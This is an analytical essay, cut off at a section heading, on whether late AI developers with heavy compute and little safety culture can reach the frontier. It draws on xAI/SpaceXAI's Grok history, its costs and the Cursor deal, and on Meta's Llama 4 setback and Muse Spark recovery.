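# Can late entrants with abundant compute and little safety culture reach the AI frontier quickly?

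## What the question asks and how it could be answered

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have led for most of the time since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022. Other companies started later and have tried to catch up by buying very large amounts of computing power. The best known is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which is now SpaceXAI, a division of SpaceX. It trains its Grok models in data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. Some of the newcomers did little visible safety work in the process. How quickly does such spending close the gap with the leaders, and does the gap stay closed?

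The frontier is the capability level of the best AI models at a given date. People outside the companies mostly see the public frontier, which leaves out models that developers have built but not released. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the public frontier, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research organisation Epoch AI fits this single score from each model's results on many tests and reports it in *AI software progress*. A late entrant is a developer that began or restarted building frontier models after others already had them. Meta had built language models for years, but it counts as a late entrant because it changed course in 2025. The lag is the number of months since the leading developer first had a model as capable as the follower's best one.

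### How developers make a frontier model

Developers first pretrain a large language model, which means training a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing and code. Researchers track progress through the pretraining loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good attempts. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Reinforcement learning can matter a great deal. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss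 but capability scores of 127 and 149. A late entrant could pay for an enormous pretraining run and still fall well short of the frontier because its reinforcement learning was poor.

Before the training run that produces a released model, developers test ideas at small scale, enlarge the ones that work, generate synthetic training data and train models they never release. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the run or runs that produce one released model. R&D compute is all the computing a developer uses for research and development, including failed runs and experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final runs of released models. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers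 that disclosed their spending when they went public. The final runs' share of actual operations is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

That split matters to late entrants because, if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a follower who learns the answer from the leaders can avoid much of that spending. This passing of knowledge to followers is called spillover, and it happens through papers, hiring, rumour and the study of released products. One route is distillation, which in the loose industry sense means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore put a larger share of their R&D compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and they draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

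Software progress takes researchers as well as compute. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers come up with ideas and write the code to test them, and R&D compute runs the tests. Tadepalli borrows a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. Taken at face value, it implies that a company with ten times a rival's R&D compute and an equal research staff would progress about 2.8 times as fast. The exponents are guesses, but it is plausible that extra compute helps, with diminishing returns unless the research staff grows too.

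Of these inputs, compute is the one that money buys most directly. A company can rent chips by the hour, but it has to persuade good researchers to join, and it can't buy the knowledge of what works on an open market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies. It also gives a tentative estimate that the five frontier developers with the most compute had under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That left plenty for a newcomer with cash, though hourly prices rose by about 30% in 2026 as OpenAI and Anthropic took more of the supply.

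Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic's 2025 expenses were about $9.7 billion, with $4.1 billion for R&D compute, $2.7 billion for inference (running finished models for customers), and $2.9 billion for staff and all other costs. The cost of entry keeps rising. According to Josh You's figures in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

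Algorithmic progress works against that rise. It consists of improvements in methods and data that let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. If a better method halves the compute a given result needs, the developer's effective compute has doubled. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a guess that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, so the rate is very uncertain. Followers benefit in particular from the fall in compute needed to match a capability that already exists. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates this fall at 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. Even at the bottom of that range, a developer matching a capability a year late would need a sixteenth of the compute. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download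 and run, also help newcomers, who can inspect them or build on them.

The question also concerns safety culture, meaning what a developer does about risk in practice. That covers the staff who work on it, the testing before a release, any published safety framework (a document that ties dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards) and whether anyone has the power to stop a launch. Skipping this work seems to save little compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute during one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). By Greenblatt's formula, moving that 6% to other research would speed a company up by about 3%. The estimate covers one week at one company, by its own count. It also leaves out staff time and the weeks that testing can add before a launch, which are probably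 where any speed from neglecting safety would come from.

### Three meanings of "reaching the frontier"

The easiest version of reaching the frontier is to match the best public model on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, at a single release. One well-funded effort may be enough, because the target is known, others have shown it is reachable, and the cost of reaching it falls by the month.

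Staying level through several releases is harder, because the frontier is speeding up. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch index grew almost twice as fast over a recent two-year period as over the two years before. OpenAI's own figures for pretraining loss show a sharper change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line to these figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. For a company six months behind in both periods, the gap in loss would be about seven times as large in the later one. Staying level also takes income or patient investors, since each release costs more than the last.

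Matching the leaders' unreleased models is hardest of all. Kaplan's charts include three such Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the charts, puts the November model well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. A rival that matched Fable 5.2 that December would still have been behind the November model.

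Release dates therefore tend to make followers look closer to the leader than they are. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a follower equals it in June. The lag is two months if counted from the release, but five if counted from when the leader finished the model. (The true lag would be shorter if the follower also had a better model in-house.) Outsiders can rarely make this correction. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, got unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. Anthropic has also complained that the world cannot see inside AI laboratories. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier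 labs* proposes regular reporting on, among other things, how developers divide up their compute.

The answer could be yes if the question is about matching the frontier with a single release, no if it is about keeping up, and unknown if it is about unreleased models. People who disagree about late entrants are sometimes answering different versions of the question.

### What depends on the answer

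Several plans for making AI safer assume that the leaders' position is secure. One such assumption is that the leaders can slow down without being overtaken. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that coordinated slowing would give developers time for safety work without costing them their commercial advantage or the United States its lead. This depends heavily on the slowdown including every close competitor. An outsider six months behind that kept up its pace would draw level during a six-month halt by everyone else. Amodei proposes slower progress rather than a halt, but that would also narrow the gap, only more gradually. The 1,171 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company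 making the proposal was winning the race at the time, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

A second belief is that safety norms among a few developers end up protecting everyone. Amodei (2026) states it most fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he calls it "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He thinks a company influences its rivals most when it leads the field, but concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field. This influence depends on rivals wanting the same recruits and customers. A company that could reach the frontier by spending heavily, without needing people who care about safety, would feel less pressure to adopt these practices.

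The third belief is that rules need to reach only a few firms, because only a few can afford the largest training runs. Much of this thinking relies on monitoring compute. Plan A, a proposed international agreement, would let algorithmic advances become public on the assumption that authorities monitor every computing cluster big enough to exploit them. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took under 10^26 operations each, some far fewer. The pseudonymous backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for such plans, since clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be big enough. Another commenter replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more. Another difficulty, as Denain and Wu point out, is that people who discuss compute thresholds often mean the final run, which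 is the smaller part of what a developer spends.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Company histories are the most direct evidence on this question because they follow a whole effort, from the first chips to the model releases. But there are few of them, and people choose which companies to study after the outcomes are known. Companies that spent heavily and failed receive less attention than those that reached the frontier, so the famous cases probably make spending look more reliable than it is. Entrants also started at different times, when different amounts of the leaders' knowledge were available, so one company's timetable may be a poor guide to another's.

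Measuring lag across many models avoids the problem of hand-picked cases, but it depends on benchmarks, which can mislead. Developers can train for a test, which raises the score more than the ability. Tests also stop separating models well as scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a long-standing general knowledge exam, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, the newsletter Understanding AI puts the realistic maximum near 93%. A follower can score close to the leader on such a test even if it is far behind in ability. Harder tests help for a while, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

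Researchers use statistical regressions to try to separate the contribution of compute from that of skill. These regressions can include only models with published results and compute that is known or can be estimated. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzes 809 models, a large sample for the field. The sample ends in March 2025 and excludes reasoning models (those that work through a problem at length before answering). The analysis relies on one main benchmark and uses an outside website's estimates for the compute of important closed models. The paper reports that the main pattern held without those estimates.

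The method's weakness for this question is that its estimates for individual companies are imprecise. In the main regression, xAI's estimated efficiency is about 13 times that of small developers for the same compute, but the range within one standard error is 1.5 to nearly 120 times. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are about as imprecise. We can therefore learn something from the method about compute in general, but very little about whether a given late entrant uses it well.

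Some regressions also assume that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time, so they can't be used to compare leaders with followers. Epoch AI's essay on software progress acknowledges that its author once used such a model, and cites a critic's argument that the true rate of progress might be as much as nine times slower than the model implied.

Formal models, which describe a race or a research process in equations, make the reasoning explicit, but their conclusions depend on the assumptions built into them. METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's speed-up in Anthropic's research. When Tadepalli added the assumption that Anthropic would expand its R&D compute in step with the help it got from AI, the share fell below half. Similarly, in a model of a race, no lead lasts if the modeller assumes that followers can copy easily. Formal models are good for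 finding out which assumption a conclusion needs, but somebody then has to check that assumption.

Evidence on safety practice comes mostly from what developers disclose, which outside groups use to grade them. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing therefore looks much like one that does not test. Commitments and laws are easier to interpret because their text specifies who is bound and what they must do. But the text cannot show whether a company will keep a promise once a less careful rival has caught up, and few promises have yet been tested in that situation.

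## xAI, 2023 to 2026: the closest case to the question

xAI fits the question better than any other company. Musk founded it after ChatGPT had already made OpenAI famous, bought compute on a scale that few rivals matched, and paid visibly less attention to safety than the leaders did. (xAI released Grok 4, for instance, without the safety report that usually accompanies a frontier model.) Its models came close to the public frontier twice, and both times the leaders pulled ahead again within weeks.

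### From founding to Grok 4

Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023 and announced it that July with eleven co-founders, who had worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and similar organizations. Its researchers already knew a good deal about how the leading labs trained their models. xAI released its first Grok that November and said it beat GPT-3.5, which had powered the original ChatGPT, but not GPT-4.

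In 2024 xAI built Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. xAI got the first cluster running in 122 days, helped by reusing the shell of an existing building. It then doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in another 92 days, for a total of about seven months. SpaceX repeated the 122-day figure in the IPO prospectus it filed in May 2026.

xAI trained Grok 3 on Colossus and released it in February 2025. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, an early version took first place and became the first model to score above 1,400. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access, put it at around the level of OpenAI's strongest models. xAI's own charts were less trustworthy. On one maths exam they credited Grok 3 with the answer it gave most often over 64 attempts, but left out the same figure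 for OpenAI's o3-mini, which was ahead on single attempts.

Grok 4 followed in July 2025 and did better. Artificial Analysis, whose respected index combines many benchmarks, gave it 73, against 70 for both OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI, then just over two years old, had the top public model on that index for a few weeks. Grok 4 also scored about 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to resist memorisation, roughly double the previous best for a public model. Neither the index nor ARC-AGI-2 tested the long coding jobs on which Grok would soon prove weak.

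SpaceX told investors that Grok reached frontier-level scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, within two years of its first release, and that other leading developers had reported slower progress. That is plausible, but followers should progress faster because they can use methods that others had to discover. xAI released its first reasoning model five months after OpenAI had shown that reinforcement learning could produce a strong one.

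### The slide

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, four weeks after Grok 4, and narrowly took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. Google and Anthropic released stronger models that November. xAI kept releasing models, but by March 2026 it was about seven months behind, roughly level with the best model of August 2025. If Grok 4 was level with the frontier in July 2025, xAI took eight months to make the progress that the leaders made in one. The difference in speed was probably smaller than that, since benchmarks may have overstated Grok 4's abilities.

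xAI had particular trouble with coding. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) describes SpaceX engineers who were slow to adopt Grok because rival tools worked better, and xAI staff who used Anthropic's Claude to write code. The reports come from anonymous insiders, but employees have good reason to use their own company's product, so their reluctance is better evidence than most benchmarks.

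Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who had led much of the engineering, left xAI in August 2025, and by the end of March 2026 all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left. Musk wrote that month that xAI had not been built right the first time and was being rebuilt from its foundations.

By then SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, had acquired xAI, paying in shares in February 2026. Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials* describes the satellite internet service Starlink as effectively subsidising xAI. The 2025 results fit that description, since SpaceX's connectivity business, mostly Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion while the AI business lost $6.4 billion.

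SpaceX then made two deals that shaped the rest of the year. The first, in April, was with Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes a code editor for programming with AI models. SpaceX would supply compute, and the two companies would work together to improve Grok and perhaps build new models. SpaceX also gained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares, and would owe $10 billion in fees if it didn't. It completed the purchase in August.

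In May SpaceX agreed to rent capacity at Colossus and its larger successor, Colossus II, to Anthropic, one of the leaders it had tried to overtake with compute. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. SpaceX described the deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity and told investors it could still train its own models, including Grok 5, which was then in training at Colossus II.

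### The second approach

SpaceXAI, as the unit was now called, released Grok 4.5 in early July 2026. Moon (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* that it was the first model the company trained with Cursor. It was meant to compete with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*. According to Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), the underlying model had 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as the model then handling most Grok traffic on X, Musk's social network. SpaceXAI added Cursor's data in a later stage of training. Musk said the model was close to Claude Opus in early tests, or perhaps ahead of it, and promised a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year.

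Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August. SpaceXAI claimed that it matched GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 (Hall, 2026, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*), and this time an outside test largely supported the claim. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* reports that Grok 4.6 is essentially even with GPT-5.6 Sol Max on the Artificial Analysis index and just behind Fable 5 Max. ("Max" is the setting in which a model works longest on each problem.) John Belton, a portfolio manager quoted in the same article, did not think that SpaceX or Meta had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic.

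Musk didn't think so either. That same month, on the day the Cursor purchase closed, he told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. He also briefly renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". The New York Times saw the messages, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised the Times report in *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026).

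Grok could be level with the frontier and behind it in the same month partly because an index averages many tests, and Grok 4.6 was much weaker on some of them than on others. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests multi-hour command-line tasks, it scored 20.3% against 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, by SpaceXAI's own later figures. Axios points out that the leaders also had stronger unreleased models. Musk may also have been exaggerating to push his engineers.

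Musk had predicted that Grok 4.7 would arrive within three to four weeks and exceed all current models. It arrived after nearly six weeks, on 21 September, and did not exceed them all. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on five of seven benchmarks and Claude Fable 5.1 on three. It led both rivals on electrical engineering and legal work. On Terminal-Bench it nearly doubled its predecessor's score to 38.0%, but Fable 5.1 scored 57.9%. Grok 4.7 was also much cheaper, at $6 per million output tokens (the word fragments by which developers are billed), against $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Fable 5.1.

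Companies choose which benchmarks to publish, and one of these seven came from Cursor, which SpaceX by then owned. The main comparison also uses OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, which led the Epoch index that month. Astra appears only in some additional charts. In the chart for GDPval, a test of professional office work, Grok 4.7 scored 1,695, Astra 1,542 and Fable 5.1 1,735. Even Grok 4.6 beat Astra on GDPval, so the test is probably a poor guide to overall capability.

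By December the strongest public models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and SpaceXAI's comparisons include none of them. Musk's own assessment is the best available indication of how Grok compared with them. In November he told employees that SpaceX was behind Anthropic and OpenAI in AI development, and that renting out its compute would earn more than using all of it for SpaceX's own products. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Musk now cared more about how much money each chip earned than about benchmark scores. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company was also sidelining projects such as Grok Imagine, its image and video generator.

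Grok 5 was meant to change this. In May, SpaceX said it was already in training. In August, the company still hoped to feed it all of SpaceX's engineering data by the end of the year, according to *SpaceX首次财报电话会议万字实录* (瓦砾村夫, 2026), a Chinese transcript of SpaceX's first earnings call. The models SpaceXAI released that summer and in September were Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7.

### How fast, and for how long

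| Date | Event | Months since founding |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Musk incorporates xAI | 0 |
| November 2023 | First Grok, behind GPT-4 | 8 |
| February 2025 | Grok 3, near the public frontier | 23 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4, first on the Artificial Analysis index | 28 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 takes first place | 29 |
| March 2026 | About seven months behind | 36 |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6, level with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same index | 41 |
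| November 2026 | Musk tells staff that SpaceX is behind | 44 |

xAI therefore needed just under two years to get near the public frontier, counting from its founding to Grok 3. The clock can start later. xAI began training on Colossus in July 2024, so Grok 3 came only about seven months after the company had a very large cluster to use. That shorter figure may be the better guide for a company that already has a research team and lacks only chips. It would mislead anyone starting from scratch, because xAI had spent more than a year hiring people and building smaller models before Colossus was ready.

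xAI's first period of near-parity lasted about six months if measured from Grok 3 to GPT-5, although OpenAI and Google released better models than Grok 3 during the spring. Counting only the time Grok 4 led the index, it lasted four weeks.

Grok 4.6 came 13 months after Grok 4 and five months after the low point of March 2026, a fast recovery from a seven-month lag. But SpaceXAI's September charts already include GPT-6 Astra, so Grok 4.6 was level with OpenAI's best public model for at most 40 days.

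All these intervals come from public releases, which tend to flatter a follower, and mostly from a single index.

### What it cost

The prospectus gives figures for SpaceX's AI business going back to 2023. The power figure is the nominal electricity draw of its AI computers at the end of each period.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI computers (gigawatts) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
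| Operating loss ($ billion) | 4.0 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 2.5 |

The losses add up to about $14.4 billion, but that total includes X, formerly Twitter, as well as the cost of Grok. SpaceX counts X in the same business because Musk merged it with xAI in 2025. This distorts the totals so much that the business shows a $4 billion loss for 2023, when it had almost no AI computers.

Capital spending is a better guide, since most of what an AI business buys is data centres and chips. It came to $12.7 billion in 2025, according to the investor Tunguz, and $7.72 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, for a total of about $20.4 billion in fifteen months. The 2025 figure alone exceeds the $9.7 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent in total that year. The comparison is rough, because xAI was buying chips that would last for years while Anthropic mostly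 rented. But lower spending does not explain why xAI lost ground to Anthropic in 2025.

Spending kept rising. SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of AI compute by the end of June and aimed for more than 2 by the end of the year, according to 瓦砾村夫. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company's capital spending across all businesses reached $19.6 billion in the third quarter, and analysts expected about $70 billion for the year.

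In 2026 the AI business began to bring in substantial revenue. It made $818 million in the first quarter, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Gerut puts its third-quarter revenue at $7.56 billion, more than half of SpaceX's total. Part of the increase came from buying Cursor, and a large part was rent from other developers. SpaceX and Anthropic amended their contracts several times between May and October, and the total could now reach $120.5 billion. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which was due in December. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on compute from all its suppliers in the third quarter of 2026.

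Google is also a customer. 凤凰网 cites a SpaceX filing under which Google pays $920 million a month, from October 2026 to June 2029, for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. (Faisal puts the fee at roughly $800 million.) At the higher figure, each chip earns about $8,400 a month, so using 100,000 of them for a month-long training run would cost SpaceX about $840 million in lost rent. A late entrant with poor results has to justify every experiment against that lost rent. Musk seems to have reasoned similarly. He made some engineers report every week on why they needed their GPUs, and warned that anyone who wasted them while the company was behind could lose their job.

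The rental market also lowers the risk for other companies thinking of entering late. Normally a company that builds a giant data centre and then fails to make a good model has wasted its money, but SpaceX found that the leaders would pay billions a month to rent the same chips. As long as compute remains scarce, other late entrants can rent out their chips if their models fail.

SpaceX could still make another attempt. The contracts' initial fixed periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. From the spring of 2027, SpaceX could take back a great deal of compute for Grok if it were willing to lose the income.

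### Why Grok fell behind

The record rules out a shortage of chips more clearly than any other explanation. Two months after Grok's low point in March 2026, SpaceX was renting out capacity it described as unused. By SpaceX's own figures, its computers' power draw more than tripled between March 2025 and March 2026. Over the same period, Grok went from near the frontier to seven months behind, which fits poorly with the SpaceX prospectus's claim that, for complex reasoning, compute is directly correlated with the quality of intelligence. But the leaders were expanding too. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year, so xAI may not have been gaining on it in relative terms.

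The loss of the co-founders is the most obvious alternative explanation, but the dates fit poorly. Only three of the eleven had left by the end of August 2025, and the other eight left between January and March 2026, when Grok was already well behind. Some of them probably left because the company was losing, or because the merger with SpaceX had changed what they were working for. Babuschkin's departure coincided with the start of the slide, and losing less famous researchers could have mattered just as much, but outsiders can't see who was doing the important work.

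Greenblatt's formula gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and R&D compute an exponent of 0.45. By this formula, losing half of its effective research labour would have slowed xAI's progress by about a third, and making up for the loss would have taken 2^(0.55/0.45), or about 2.3, times as much R&D compute. xAI's total compute grew by more than that in the year to March 2026. If the formula is roughly right and xAI was putting the new chips to good use, even a very serious loss of staff shouldn't have brought progress almost to a halt.

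The second condition may well have failed. Unused capacity suggests that xAI was building data centres faster than its researchers could find good uses for them. Musk's complaints about wasted GPUs also suggest this, but he made them later and was looking for someone to blame. It is harder to say whether the training runs themselves were inefficient. The regression by Mertens and colleagues can't settle this, because its data end before the slide began.

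That leaves the research itself, and coding data in particular. xAI had done well on exam-like problems, where it could find or make plenty of questions with known answers. Teaching a model to work on a large codebase for hours requires different material, such as records of how programmers set tasks, reject bad attempts and revise their plans. OpenAI and Anthropic got a steady supply of this material from their popular coding products, and xAI's own engineers sometimes preferred Claude.

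SpaceX gave much the same explanation in its prospectus. It told investors that coding work provides rapid feedback and data that a computer can check, and that access to Cursor's data would improve Grok's training. SpaceX was about to spend $60 billion on Cursor, so it had a reason to talk up the purchase, and the price also covered a fast-growing business with many customers. Even so, $60 billion is nearly three times what SpaceX had spent on data centres and other AI equipment over the previous fifteen months. Musk evidently thought, probably correctly, that Grok lacked something that more chips would not provide.

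### Why it recovered

Cursor is also the obvious candidate to explain the recovery. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 less than three months after the two companies announced their agreement, and Grok 4.6 a month later. Cursor had trained its own coding models, so SpaceX gained experienced people along with the data. The timing suggests that Cursor helped, but SpaceXAI changed several things at once. Grok 4.5 had a base model three times as large as the one in everyday use on X, it used Cursor's data, and Cursor's staff helped build it. Nobody outside the company can say how much each change contributed.

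Comparing Grok 4.6 with Grok 4.7 is somewhat cleaner, because Cursor was involved in both. SpaceXAI attributes the improvement to a larger base model and a longer reinforcement learning run on harder tasks, many of which take hours to complete. Scores rose from 20.3% to 38.0% on Terminal-Bench, from 53% to 64% on the electrical engineering test, and from 40.4% to 46.3% on the Cursor benchmark. More compute helped at this stage, but SpaceXAI may not have been able to assemble the harder tasks without Cursor. The most likely explanation is that Cursor helped SpaceX make better use of compute it already had.

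SpaceX achieved all this while renting out more and more of its capacity, which is further evidence that the number of chips had not been the main limit. That may have changed, as 凤凰网 reports that the growing rental business is now affecting SpaceX's own AI research.

Grok may also have improved by copying. In April 2026, Musk was asked under oath, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, whether xAI had used distillation on OpenAI's models to train Grok. He answered that AI companies generally did this, and when pressed for a yes or no he said "partly". This establishes that xAI trained on a rival's outputs to some extent, but not how much that contributed or to which versions of Grok.

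Musk testified before Grok 4.5 existed, when Grok was far behind. Whatever distillation xAI had done by then had not kept it near the frontier. That distillation may have done more to speed up xAI's first approach to the frontier than its second.

The Cursor purchase opened another route for rivals' outputs to reach Grok. Cursor's editor has long let programmers choose between models from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so its session records probably contain a lot of code that those models wrote. SpaceX lists programmers' prompts, revisions and software design decisions among the valuable data, but does not mention the models' answers. If SpaceXAI trained on the answers too, some of the apparent benefit of Cursor's data comes from learning from Claude and GPT.

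## Other well-funded entrants: Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Inflection and Anthropic

xAI got near the public frontier within about two years and twice failed to stay there. Other companies with plenty of money and chips have tried the same thing, and their results differ so much that it is hard to call any path typical. Meta fell much further behind than xAI and came back faster. Inflection gave up after two years. Microsoft and Amazon own enormous amounts of computing power, yet neither has clearly matched the leaders with a model of its own. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, also started late and became one of the leaders.

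### Meta's fall and recovery

Meta first came near the frontier in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. It took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, nearly twice as many as GPT-4. It scored 129.1 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with about 126 for GPT-4 at its release and 150 for GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed 129 a month earlier and GPT-4o had nearly reached it in May, so Meta was one to two months behind.

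Llama 4, which followed in April 2025, was a flop. Epoch AI scores its Maverick version at 133.1. OpenAI's o1-preview had passed that level the previous September, so the lag had grown to about seven months, and Google's best model was already 12 points higher. An obvious reason for the gap is that Meta had no reasoning model, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all did. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model either, scored 137.6 when it came out nine days later.

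Meta also damaged its credibility. Critics alleged that benchmark answers had leaked into Llama 4's training data, according to *Life After Llama*. A Meta executive denied this at the time (Fortune, 2026). Meta had also entered Chatbot Arena with a version of Maverick that differed from the one it released.

A shortage of chips is a poor explanation for Llama 4. Training Maverick took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, a seventeenth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 the year before, and Meta could have used far more. It had previewed Behemoth, a much larger Llama 4 model, but never released it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions reports that Meta discussed dropping Behemoth in favour of a closed model.

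Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then started again. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg recruited researchers himself and, according to Epoch AI, hand-delivered soup to some of them, offered enormous pay and promised the division as much compute as anyone in the industry had.

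At the end of 2025 Meta owned chips equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute. Meta used many of them to choose posts and adverts for Facebook and Instagram, so Epoch AI thinks the new division probably had less compute than OpenAI, which had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s.

The division released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, Meta's first new release in a year. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave it a score of 52, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18. On Epoch AI's index Muse Spark scores 155.1, which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had both passed two months earlier, on 5 February. The day before the release, Meta's best model was still Maverick, which the leaders had matched almost 19 months earlier.

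The two-month figure is imprecise because Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Muse Spark runs from 151.5 to 163.7, and at the bottom of that range the lag would be nearly five months. Muse Spark was also weaker at agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task using tools. It scored 1,427 on Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval, compared with 1,676 for GPT-5.4.

Meta's recovery took eight or ten months, depending on the starting point. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) dates the start of the overhaul to fourteen months before October 2026, or August 2025, which was eight months before Muse Spark. The Scale AI deal was ten months before Muse Spark. Meta already had data centres, a large engineering staff and several generations of Llama to build on, so the fair comparison is with the seven months xAI took to release Grok 3 once it could train on Colossus. A company that already has a team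 and chips seems to need somewhat under a year.

Much of what Meta needed was probably already known elsewhere. VentureBeat reports Meta's claim that Muse Spark gets its reasoning abilities with less than a tenth of the compute Maverick took. Epoch AI guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year across the whole field, so Meta may have caught up with a year of other people's progress rather than made a breakthrough.

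### Whether Meta stayed close

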